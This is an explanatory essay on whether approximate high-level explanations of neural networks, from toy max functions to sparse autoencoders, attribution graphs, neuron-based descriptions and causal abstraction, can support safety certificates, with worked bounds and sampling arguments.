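# Can approximate high-level explanations of neural networks certify their behaviour?

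## Certificates, explanations and the step between them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. The largest language models contain billions of these numbers. Anyone with a model's files can read them all, but doing so gives almost no idea of what the model will do next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work out what the parts of a trained network compute and describe this in terms that people can follow.

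Part of the motivation is safety. Engineers trust a bridge because they have a theory of why it stands, not only because it has stood so far. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes putting AI safety on a quantitative footing, reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Neural networks might become similarly reliable if people understood them well enough. But descriptions of large networks are nearly always approximate. They cover some of the computation, or get the behaviour right most of the time, and a guarantee has to hold for the rest as well.

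### Inside a network

It helps to have a network small enough to write on one line. This one takes two temperature readings, a and b, each between 0 and 10, and an operator uses it to find the higher of the two. After training, it computes

output = a + 0.98 × max(0, b − a)

A network's weights are the numbers it multiplies values by, such as the 0.98 here. A neuron is a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. The single neuron in this network computes b − a and replaces any negative result with zero. A neuron's value on a particular input is called its activation, so readings of 3 and 7 give an activation of 4 and a network output of 6.92. Larger networks stack neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input.

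Modern language models are built on a design called the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the transformer as a set of components that share one channel, the residual stream. Each component reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any layer is the original input plus the outputs of all earlier components. The toy network has a small version of this structure, in which *a* passes straight through to the output and the neuron adds a correction.

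A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. In the toy network, the feature "how far b exceeds a" has its own neuron, but this is rare in large networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that single neurons often respond to several kinds of feature at once. Researchers therefore often look for features as directions in the activations, meaning particular weighted mixtures of many neurons. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that together produce some behaviour.

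Researchers find out what a component does by interfering with it. In ablation, they remove the component's contribution, or replace it with a neutral value, and see what changes. If the toy network's neuron always outputs zero, readings of 3 and 7 give an output of 3 instead of 6.92. In activation patching, they copy an internal value from one run into another. Readings of 3 and 4 normally produce an activation of 1 and an output of 3.98. Replacing that activation with the 4 from the run on 3 and 7 raises the output to 6.92, so the neuron carries how much higher b is, not just whether it is higher.

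### A full account and a simpler one

A full mechanistic account of the toy network would be that it carries *a* forward and adds 98% of any amount by which *b* exceeds *a*. Someone who knows this can work out the output for any pair of readings, which satisfies Sharkey and colleagues' criterion for understanding a network, the ability to predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs.

A high-level explanation would be that the network reports the higher reading. This is shorter and gives the operator the information they want, but it is slightly wrong. It is exact when a is higher, but when b is higher, the network's output is too low by 2% of the gap between the readings. This shortfall, the unexplained remainder, is 0.08 for readings of 3 and 7, and 0.2 in the worst case, when the readings are 0 and 10.

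A full mechanistic account of a network is more than a printout of its weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers already know every weight and operation exactly, but that it isn't obvious how to use this knowledge to predict and control the system. They borrow three levels of description from the vision scientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. The printout describes only the implementation. A full account also has to describe the algorithm, in parts that a person can check and without losing any of the lower-level detail, which is trivial for a single neuron.

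Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish between an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network and one that goes through the same internal steps. "Reports the higher reading" would also describe a network that sorts the two readings and returns the last one, which is a different algorithm. The argument from an explanation to a certificate uses only the outputs. Matching steps may be a good reason to expect matching outputs on untried inputs, but that expectation needs its own evidence.

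### Three strengths of certificate

A certificate is a claim that a network has a stated property over stated inputs, with a stated bound or confidence, backed by evidence that others can check. For the toy network, the claim could be that the output is at least 5.5 whenever either reading is at least 6. People use the word "certificate" for claims of quite different strength, and much confusion comes from treating them as equivalent.

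The strongest claim covers every input in a set, without exceptions or probabilities, so it holds even if an adversary picks the input. Proving such a claim takes a lot of computation. According to *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021), formal verification tools at the time could typically handle hundreds to thousands of neurons, while one of the image classifiers tested in the paper had almost 37 million hidden neurons. The bounds these tools produce are often too loose to be useful.

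A weaker claim allows the property to fail on up to a stated fraction of a distribution, such as one input in a thousand. If the evidence comes from random samples, the claim also needs a confidence level, because the samples may contain unusually few failures. Such a claim doesn't identify the failing inputs, and an attacker who can search for them may be able to cause a failure every time.

Evidence without a bound is weaker than both. An attacker who searches for a bad input and finds none has learned something, but Li and colleagues observe that the search may have missed some. A plausible circuit diagram is also evidence of this kind. Such evidence can reasonably change people's minds about a network, but it doesn't measure how often the network fails. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows for an intermediate option, an estimate of an upper bound on the probability of harm that converges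 on the right value as computing power grows. How useful the estimate is before it converges depends on what anyone can show about its error.

### From the explanation to the network

Suppose that the explanation is simple enough to check, and that it has the desired property on all but a fraction α of inputs. Suppose too that the explanation and the network disagree on at most a fraction ε. Now take any input on which the network violates the property. Either the explanation violates it there as well, which happens on at most a fraction α of inputs, or the explanation and the network differ there, which happens on at most a fraction ε. There is no other possibility, so

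fraction of inputs on which the network violates the property ≤ α + ε

The argument is valid for any network, however the explanation was found, as long as all the fractions refer to the same distribution of inputs.

For example, an explanation that has a perfect safety record (α = 0) and matches the network on 99% of inputs certifies a violation rate of at most 1%. Checking the explanation more rigorously cannot lower that bound, because all of it comes from the mismatch. The true rate may well be much lower, since a disagreement can be harmless. But to certify a lower rate, somebody has to show that the disagreements are harmless, which requires knowing something about the part of the network that the explanation gets wrong.

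*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) contains a version of the argument as a theorem, with experiments on small networks. One task was to recognise strictly increasing sequences of numbers. A readable machine with two states and one memory slot classified every test sequence correctly. In effect, it remembers the last number and rejects the sequence if the next one isn't larger. A recurrent network scored 99.80% and a transformer 99.65%. The machine therefore describes the task better than it describes either network. As a description of a network, it is wrong on the inputs that the network misclassifies, which are the ones that matter most for a safety claim.

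The procedure accepts such a machine as a stand-in for a network if the two disagree on at most 30 of 600 random inputs. This supports agreement on at least 90% of inputs, with 95% confidence. The theorem then subtracts the share of inputs on which the stand-in agrees with the network but changes its answer when the input changes slightly. That share is about 0.5% if the confidence for it is also 95%. The resulting guarantee covers 89.5% of inputs at 90% confidence, although the accepted stand-ins typically agreed with their networks on more than 99% of the samples.

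Even this guarantee covers only the stability of the stand-in. The network may still change its answer on a neighbouring input where the stand-in does not. The α + ε argument works for properties that can be checked one input at a time, but a property that compares an input with its neighbours also requires the stand-in and the network to agree on those neighbours. Such disagreements did occur in the experiments, where the search found 1,837 nearby inputs that changed the stand-in's answer but not the network's.

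A claim about every input depends on how large the disagreement between the explanation and the network can get. A small ε is not enough, because a single disagreement could be a violation. If the explanation's output always clears the safety limit by at least some margin, and the network's output always differs from the explanation's by less than that margin, the network is safe on every input. In the toy network, the explanation's output is at least 6 when either reading is at least 6, and the largest disagreement is 0.2. A limit of 5.5 leaves a margin of 0.5, so the certificate holds. A limit of 5.85 leaves a margin of only 0.15, so the argument fails, even though the network's output stays above that limit (its lowest value in these cases is 5.88).

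The same thing happens with real networks. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) took 27 networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and trained a small stand-in for each with two layers of ten. A 20-neuron network is hard to read as an explanation, but the logic is the same. They computed a bound on the largest disagreement between each network and its stand-in, enlarged the unsafe region by that amount, and checked whether the stand-in stayed out of it. For 18 networks it did, which proved the originals safe. The other nine were left uncertain. Full verification showed that three of them were unsafe and six were safe, so the method failed to certify six safe networks only because the approximation was too coarse. The 18 networks that passed all had disagreement bounds of 0.0254 or less, while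 the six safe networks that didn't pass had bounds of 0.0369 or more.

Li and colleagues combine the two forms. They require a simple model's output to be within a margin of the network's on all but a fraction ε of inputs, with a stated confidence, and then check the property on the simple model with that margin added. If the toy network's readings are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 10, the simple model "reports the higher reading" is within 0.1 of the network on 87.5% of inputs. This certifies the 5.85 limit on at least 87.5% of inputs, which is a weak result because the limit holds on all of them.

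### What testing can establish

Anyone with access to a network can learn about it more directly by running it. The argument for this indirect approach is that passing every test is weak evidence that a network has no rare failures.

If a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tests with no failures. This is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. If a network passes 3,000 such tests without a failure, the upper limit is about 1 in 1,000, which is compatible with anywhere from zero to about a million failures over a billion uses.

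Ruling out rarer failures takes proportionally more tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many trials are needed for a model with a given rate of harmful output to have less than a 5% chance of passing them all: 299 for a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and 29,956 for 0.01%. Kaur rightly stresses that a few hundred prompts are good evidence about common harms but poor evidence about rare and catastrophic ones. Aviation certifiers demand failure rates far below any of these.

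The tests also have to be independent, and test prompts often aren't, because people write them in families from shared templates. With 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, Kaur's correction gives an effective sample size of about 29% of the nominal size. The 3,000 clean tests then provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 300.

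The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test. In Kaur's extreme case, all the failures lie in a region that the tests almost never sample but users enter constantly, so a system with a perfect test score could still fail almost constantly in use. Applying the limit to use requires an assumption about how test inputs relate to the inputs users give, and more tests from the same source can't establish that relationship. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a driverless car that covers a million miles without a human having to step in. (The paper infers a failure rate of probably less than one per million miles; by the rule of three, the 95% limit is three per million miles.) That estimate may stop holding if human drivers later become more aggressive around driverless cars, even though the car itself is the same.

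Testers can correct for some of this. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes sorting test cases into classes and re-weighting the results by how often a model of real use predicts each class will occur. This corrects for classes known to be over- or under-represented in the tests, but not for classes that nobody thought to include.

### The premise that is usually missing

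In the α + ε argument, α is normally easy to get because people choose explanations that are simple enough to check. But ε, or the largest disagreement in the worst-case form, is usually missing for the inputs that the certificate is supposed to cover.

For any property that can be read off the output, sampling how often an explanation agrees with the network gives no better bound than testing the network directly. If the two never disagree on 3,000 random inputs, ε is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. But testing the network for the property on the same inputs and finding no failures would give the same limit on its failure rate. Both limits depend equally on the inputs in use resembling the test inputs. An explanation improves on testing if somebody can bound its disagreement with the network in another way, for instance by reasoning from the weights. It can also help when the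 property takes too much computation to check on the network itself, as with a search through all the neighbours of an input.

Most published explanations come with no such bound. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) write that earlier automatic methods for finding circuits typically rely on heuristics or approximations and give no provable guarantee over a continuous range of inputs. Their own algorithms use verification tools to prove that a circuit agrees with the network throughout a stated region. Much of the older evidence comes from single inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that attention heads (the transformer components that move information between positions in a text) can look identical on single inputs but differ sharply when compared over a neighbourhood around each input.

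Some guarantees for explanations do exist, but they cover limited properties. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) bounds the gap between how well a concept appears to match a neuron on the data used for the comparison and how well it really matches. The bound assumes a finite list of candidate concepts and independent random samples, so it too is a sampling result, and it concerns one neuron rather than the network's behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proves that a circuit stays the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find it. This stability is useful because an explanation that changes with every small edit deserves little trust. But a circuit can stay the same under all those edits and still give different outputs from the network on the inputs that matter.

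## How full mechanistic accounts are built and how far they reach

Bounding the disagreement between an explanation and a network without sampling requires knowing how the network works. The most thorough way to learn this is to work out the network's whole computation. Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, compares this to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program file, the activations correspond to the program's memory while it runs, and the researcher wants something like the source code.

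### A small network solved by hand

Researchers have done this for a few very small networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a one-layer transformer that they had trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. (So 100 + 20 gives 7.) They found that the network treats the numbers as positions on a dial with 113 marks. For each of a handful of frequencies w, it computes the sines and cosines of wa and wb and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

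cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The network then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 99.8% as much as the correct one. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies, because the highest-scoring wrong answer differs between them.

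This formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the other 5% made the network slightly better at the task, so the unexplained remainder was harmless. But the researchers could establish that because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and a computer can run them all. Nobody can do that for a language model. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues also found that similar networks sometimes learn the same task by a different algorithm, so an account of one network needs checking again on the next. (Other researchers have since turned accounts of similarly small transformers into proofs.)

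### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Working by hand is much harder in a language model, partly because many of its neurons fire on several unrelated things. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this observation, called polysemanticity, from superposition, which is one popular explanation of it. Under superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. *The Story So Far* illustrates how combinations of neurons could do this: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A hundred neurons have 4,950 such pairs. The scheme works only if few features are active at a time, since a cat on a chair would make all three neurons fire, which would also indicate bread.

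A sparse autoencoder uses that assumption to recover the features. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Given a list of activations x, it computes a much longer list of feature values f, none of them negative and most of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ by adding up the directions of the active features in proportion to their values. In the basic version, training minimises

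‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total feature activity, weighted by λ, which sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. With λ at zero, the autoencoder can copy the activations almost perfectly without explaining anything. Raising λ reduces the number of features used to describe each activation but makes the reconstruction worse. Some newer versions limit the number of active features directly. Researchers or language models then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most. For example, researchers found a feature that stood for God in an early experiment on a model with 512 neurons.

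This objective doesn't require the features to be meaningful or to be the units the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A convincing feature label is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that feature, unless the same method does clearly worse on a suitable comparison, such as a random network.

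The reconstruction error can also matter more than it appears to. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made it predict text as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate was for an autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit requires them at several. Papers tended to report the damage as a small change in loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, but reversing even a small change in loss can take a lot of computing power. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, basically agreed and added that explainability matters as well as reconstruction. Nanda replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do properly. The estimate is now two years old. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing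 features, lists many newer autoencoders, but all of them trade some accuracy for sparsity.

An autoencoder shows what is present at one point in a network, not how the next step uses it. For that, researchers use transcoders. These imitate a whole MLP layer (one of the layers of neurons that alternate with attention in a transformer), and training compares their output with the layer's output:

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

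The transcoder T takes the layer's input and approximates the layer's output using a few active features. The connections from features in one layer to features in the next are then fixed weights that a researcher can read directly. But the transcoder may compute the right output in a different way from the original layer, and the training objective does not penalise this.

### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

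In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which uses transcoders to follow a language model's computation from prompt to answer. They trained a transcoder whose features each read from one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. They substituted it for all of the MLP layers, left the attention layers unchanged, and called the result a replacement model.

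The best replacement model for an 18-layer research model, running on its own, matched the original's most likely next word-piece on about half of a varied set of prompts. Its ε in the α + ε argument is therefore about 0.5, which is too large to support any certificate about the original.

The researchers therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, then record and fix its attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. At every layer and position, they add a correction that makes the transcoder's output equal to the original model's. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly on this prompt, but only because of the corrections, which have to be computed again for each new prompt.

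The attribution graph is a diagram of the result, with nodes for the pieces of the prompt, the active features, the candidate outputs and the corrections. The arrow from one feature to another is weighted by the first feature's direct effect on the second. With the attention patterns fixed, this effect is the first feature's activation times a constant. The corrections appear as error nodes, which have arrows going out but none coming in because the method does not explain what caused them. Researchers then prune the weaker nodes and group similar features by hand.

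Anthropic's best-known example is a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the real model with features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, at least on this prompt.

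The coverage was much less impressive. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful ones captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. At the time, a person could need several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they leave out how the model computes them. This matters for a certificate because an important computation could run through an error node or the choice of attention pattern, and the graph would show its effects but not the conditions that trigger it.

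### Training a network to be readable

Another approach is to train the network so that its computations are easier to separate. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, published in November 2025. They forced the great majority of the weights to zero throughout training, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could therefore connect to only a few others, which made it harder for the model to spread a simple computation across thousands of connections.

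For each of a set of simple tasks in Python code, they then searched for a circuit, a small set of components that could still do the task when every other component was fixed at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type from the opening mark to the end of the string.

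Another circuit computes how deeply brackets are nested by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a long run of other text would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Such a prediction is useful to a certifier because it identifies a class of failures before anyone has observed one.

However, the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and they were far smaller than commercial systems. A circuit for closing quotation marks also doesn't explain the rest of the model's behaviour. The researchers also tried linking sparse models to existing dense ones, but a guarantee about the sparse model applies to the dense one only if somebody bounds the difference between them.

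### The return to neurons

In 2026, several groups asked again whether the second network is needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that descriptions based on a language model's own MLP neurons are as sparse as those from autoencoders, and they traced circuits directly on the neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) also keeps the neuron as the unit but splits its activity into separate uses. For example, it separates a neuron's response to causation from its response to certain prepositions.

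Nick Cammarata made this argument public in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which claims that the field misread its early evidence. Cammarata had helped to produce some of that evidence at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an AI startup. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that many neurons that seem to have several unrelated jobs started with one job and developed the others from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, with newer architectural improvements while keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable, whereas 99–100% of those in the retrained network's last layer were easy to interpret.

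For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes in the opposite direction from a positive one and may have a different job. The 90% figure counts poles with a recognisable main job and doesn't measure how much of the model's output those jobs explain. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", and that some of the closer checks used small samples.

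Goodfire followed with a technical paper in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, the MLP layers are divided into blocks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The paper's main figures are easy to misread:

- The researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. The selection is made afresh for each token, so this doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless. It measures how far the influence is concentrated in a few strong activations at a time. Because loss is an average, a small rise can also include large damage on a few unusual inputs.
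- A judge model that had read a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, as opposed to random text. Random text makes this fairly easy, since most of it has nothing to do with, say, Colorado.
- Simulated activations based on the description recovered 73% of the restorable damage from switching a neuron off. If switching it off did 10 units of damage and a simulation could at best repair 8, this would mean repairing about 5.8. The simulation covered the range in which the neuron fires strongly.

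The judge could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is better evidence than a plausible label. Together these results are fairly strong evidence that neurons are a sensible thing to study. Tigges and colleagues still say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one for Colorado with a rare second use for tornadoes.

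The sparsity result seems less clear in other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's 92.2% figure also excluded the shared expert, a block of neurons that is always on. When inneratom-ai included it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

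In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output. They reported that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still have several uses, because it can make the same contribution on unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

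Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read what a neuron contributes. The J-lens translates a model's internal state into concepts by averaging over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of those positions are very noisy and corrupt the average, so the 1% figure depends partly on the quality of the lens. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the second half of the study, reports that neurons the researchers picked were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose, but better than keyword search.

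*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides contrary evidence, at least for AlexNet, an old image network. It finds that explaining the network through single neurons is less complete and less understandable than explaining it through the main directions of variation in its activations.

### Describing the neurons and accounting for the behaviour

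*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) paraphrases reactions to the October essay gathered by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

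Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. These exchanges came before the November paper. Potts's complaint about a hunch is weaker against that paper, which is backed by experiments, but Hilton's complaint is nearly as strong as before.

The figures of 90% and 0.01% can both be roughly right, even though they seem incompatible. A person could know the main job of nearly every employee in a large company and still be unable to explain why it made a particular decision. In a network, the missing knowledge includes how strongly each neuron fires, the combined effect of its weak activations, how attention moves information, and how all of these interact on a given input.

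Small gaps in understanding also add up in large models. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles at two poles per neuron, so the 2–4% that Cammarata doesn't yet understand is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons on each token. If 2% of those were not understood (Cammarata's lower figure, which may not carry over to Gemma), every prediction would involve more than 5,000 neurons that nobody understands. Most may be harmless, but someone would have to show that they are before certifying the model's behaviour.

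The 73% figure has a similar limitation. It concerns the damage from switching off one neuron while the rest of the network works normally. If descriptions replaced every neuron at once, later layers would receive inputs distorted by the earlier descriptions. These errors might cancel out or build up, and the single-neuron figure doesn't show which.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, congratulates Goodfire on the work but measures it against the original purpose of the field, which included anticipating harmful behaviour before anyone encounters it. Descriptions that fit ordinary text well can still be wrong about the situations that matter for that purpose. Difficulties of this kind are part of why two of the largest interpretability teams have turned away from full accounts, Google DeepMind's in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*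 and Anthropic's in a December 2026 statement by Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*.

### How hard the search for circuits can be

AI agents may soon do most of the labour. Goodfire already uses them to write and test neuron descriptions, and reading millions of neurons is now conceivable. But some of the difficulty is mathematical, and adding more agents or people won't remove it. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, 2025) examines this part of the problem.

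Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that finding the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network on one input is NP-hard. So no method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network, unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Trying every subset of components in a network with 100 components would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰, and each extra component doubles the number.

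A circuit that must match the network on every input is even harder to find. Even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out disagreement on every possible input, which is the kind of check a worst-case certificate needs. Many versions of the problem remain hard when the network is shallow or the circuit is small, and when a circuit provably close to the smallest would be enough.

They also found some easier problems. In one, a researcher puts a network's components in any order and tests whether the first half reproduces the output on a chosen input. If it does, the researcher tries a shorter list, and if it doesn't, a longer one. Each test halves the gap between a list that fails and a list that works, until the two differ by a single component. With 1,000 components, this takes about ten tests. The longer list is a working circuit that fails without its last component. Many of its other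 components may be unnecessary, though, and the result covers only that input.

These results cover the worst case and leave open how hard the problem is for trained networks. The proofs rely on networks constructed to encode difficult logic puzzles, and training on text may never produce anything similar. Software routinely solves enormous logic problems from engineering, even though they belong to a class that is comparably hard in the worst case. Gao and colleagues' sparse models also suggest that developers can make the search easier by how they train a network.

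A certificate also doesn't need the smallest circuit. A larger one will do if it is still simple enough to check, and Hadad, Katz and Bassan's algorithms already prove agreement for limited regions of input. Whether this can be done for a large language model is an empirical question, and a useful first step would be to measure how quickly the computation needed for such proofs grows as trained networks get bigger.

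## How approximate high-level descriptions are built

Researchers can also start by guessing a simple account of what a network does, then check how well the network fits it. This takes much less work than a full mechanistic account but leaves more out. These simple accounts range from precise claims about a few internal variables to a one-paragraph theory of how a chatbot behaves, and they fail in different ways.

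### Causal abstraction

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c, and a researcher thinks that it first computes S = a + b, holds S in a particular group of neurons, and then adds c. The researcher can't confirm this from the outputs alone, because a network that started with b + c would give the same answers. To test it, they can run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6), then run the base input again while overwriting the chosen neurons with their values from the source run. If the researcher is right, S is now 9 and c is still 3, so the output should be 12. An output of 6 would mean that the neurons made no difference, and 15 would suggest that they hold the whole sum.

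An output of 12 doesn't establish that the neurons hold a + b, because the output would also be 12 if they held b + c (1 + 11) or a + c (2 + 10). All three hypotheses predict 12 because each number in the source is 3 more than in the base, so swapping any two adds 6. A source of (4, 6, 9) separates them, since the predicted output is then 13 for a + b, 16 for b + c and 15 for a + c. A good test needs many swaps, including some for which the hypotheses predict different outputs.

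Such a swap is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which a simple model predicts the result. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds a general theory on it. The researcher supplies an alignment, which assigns a group of neurons to each variable in the simple model and translates the neurons' values into values of that variable. The description ignores any neurons left over. The simple model is an exact abstraction if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same outcome as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the simple model.

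Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that picks the higher of two positive numbers, x and y. Its three neurons compute how far x exceeds y, how far y exceeds x, and x + y, and the network outputs half their total. To simplify it, they drop the third neuron, whose value comes straight from the inputs, merge the other two into one variable, and reduce that variable to a yes or no. The simplified description is "if x is at least y, return x; otherwise return y".

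The simple model agrees with the network on every pair of numbers, but not under every swap. Copying the values of the two merged neurons from a run on (9, 1) into a run on (3, 7) makes the network output 9, whereas the simple model predicts 3. The network outputs 9 because the copied values encode the gap between 9 and 1, which is 8, and half of 8 + 3 + 7 is 9.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats a score of 100% as exact abstraction and any lower score as the degree of approximate abstraction. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the score is just how often the network and the simple model give the same output. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, the measure compares only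 outputs even when the two inputs differ, so it does not check the simple model's other variables and mechanisms.

In a large model, a variable rarely has its own set of neurons, so a method called distributed alignment search looks for directions in the activations. It rotates the activations, replaces a few of the base input's rotated coordinates with the source input's, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until the outputs match the simple model's predictions as often as possible. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues with scaling the method up to large language models in 2023. They applied it to Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters, and found two yes-or-no variables behind its solution to a simple numerical problem. Because the rotation is trained to produce a match,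 only its score on fresh inputs counts as evidence.

Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, on a logic task where the answer is yes if A and B are both true, or if C is true. They tested whether an intermediate point in the network held the final answer, and got an accuracy of about 78%. That location tracked only C, which settles the answer whenever A and B aren't both true. Each of the three was true half the time, so a location holding only C would score about 81%. A wrong hypothesis can therefore score high enough to be mistaken for a slightly noisy version of the right one.

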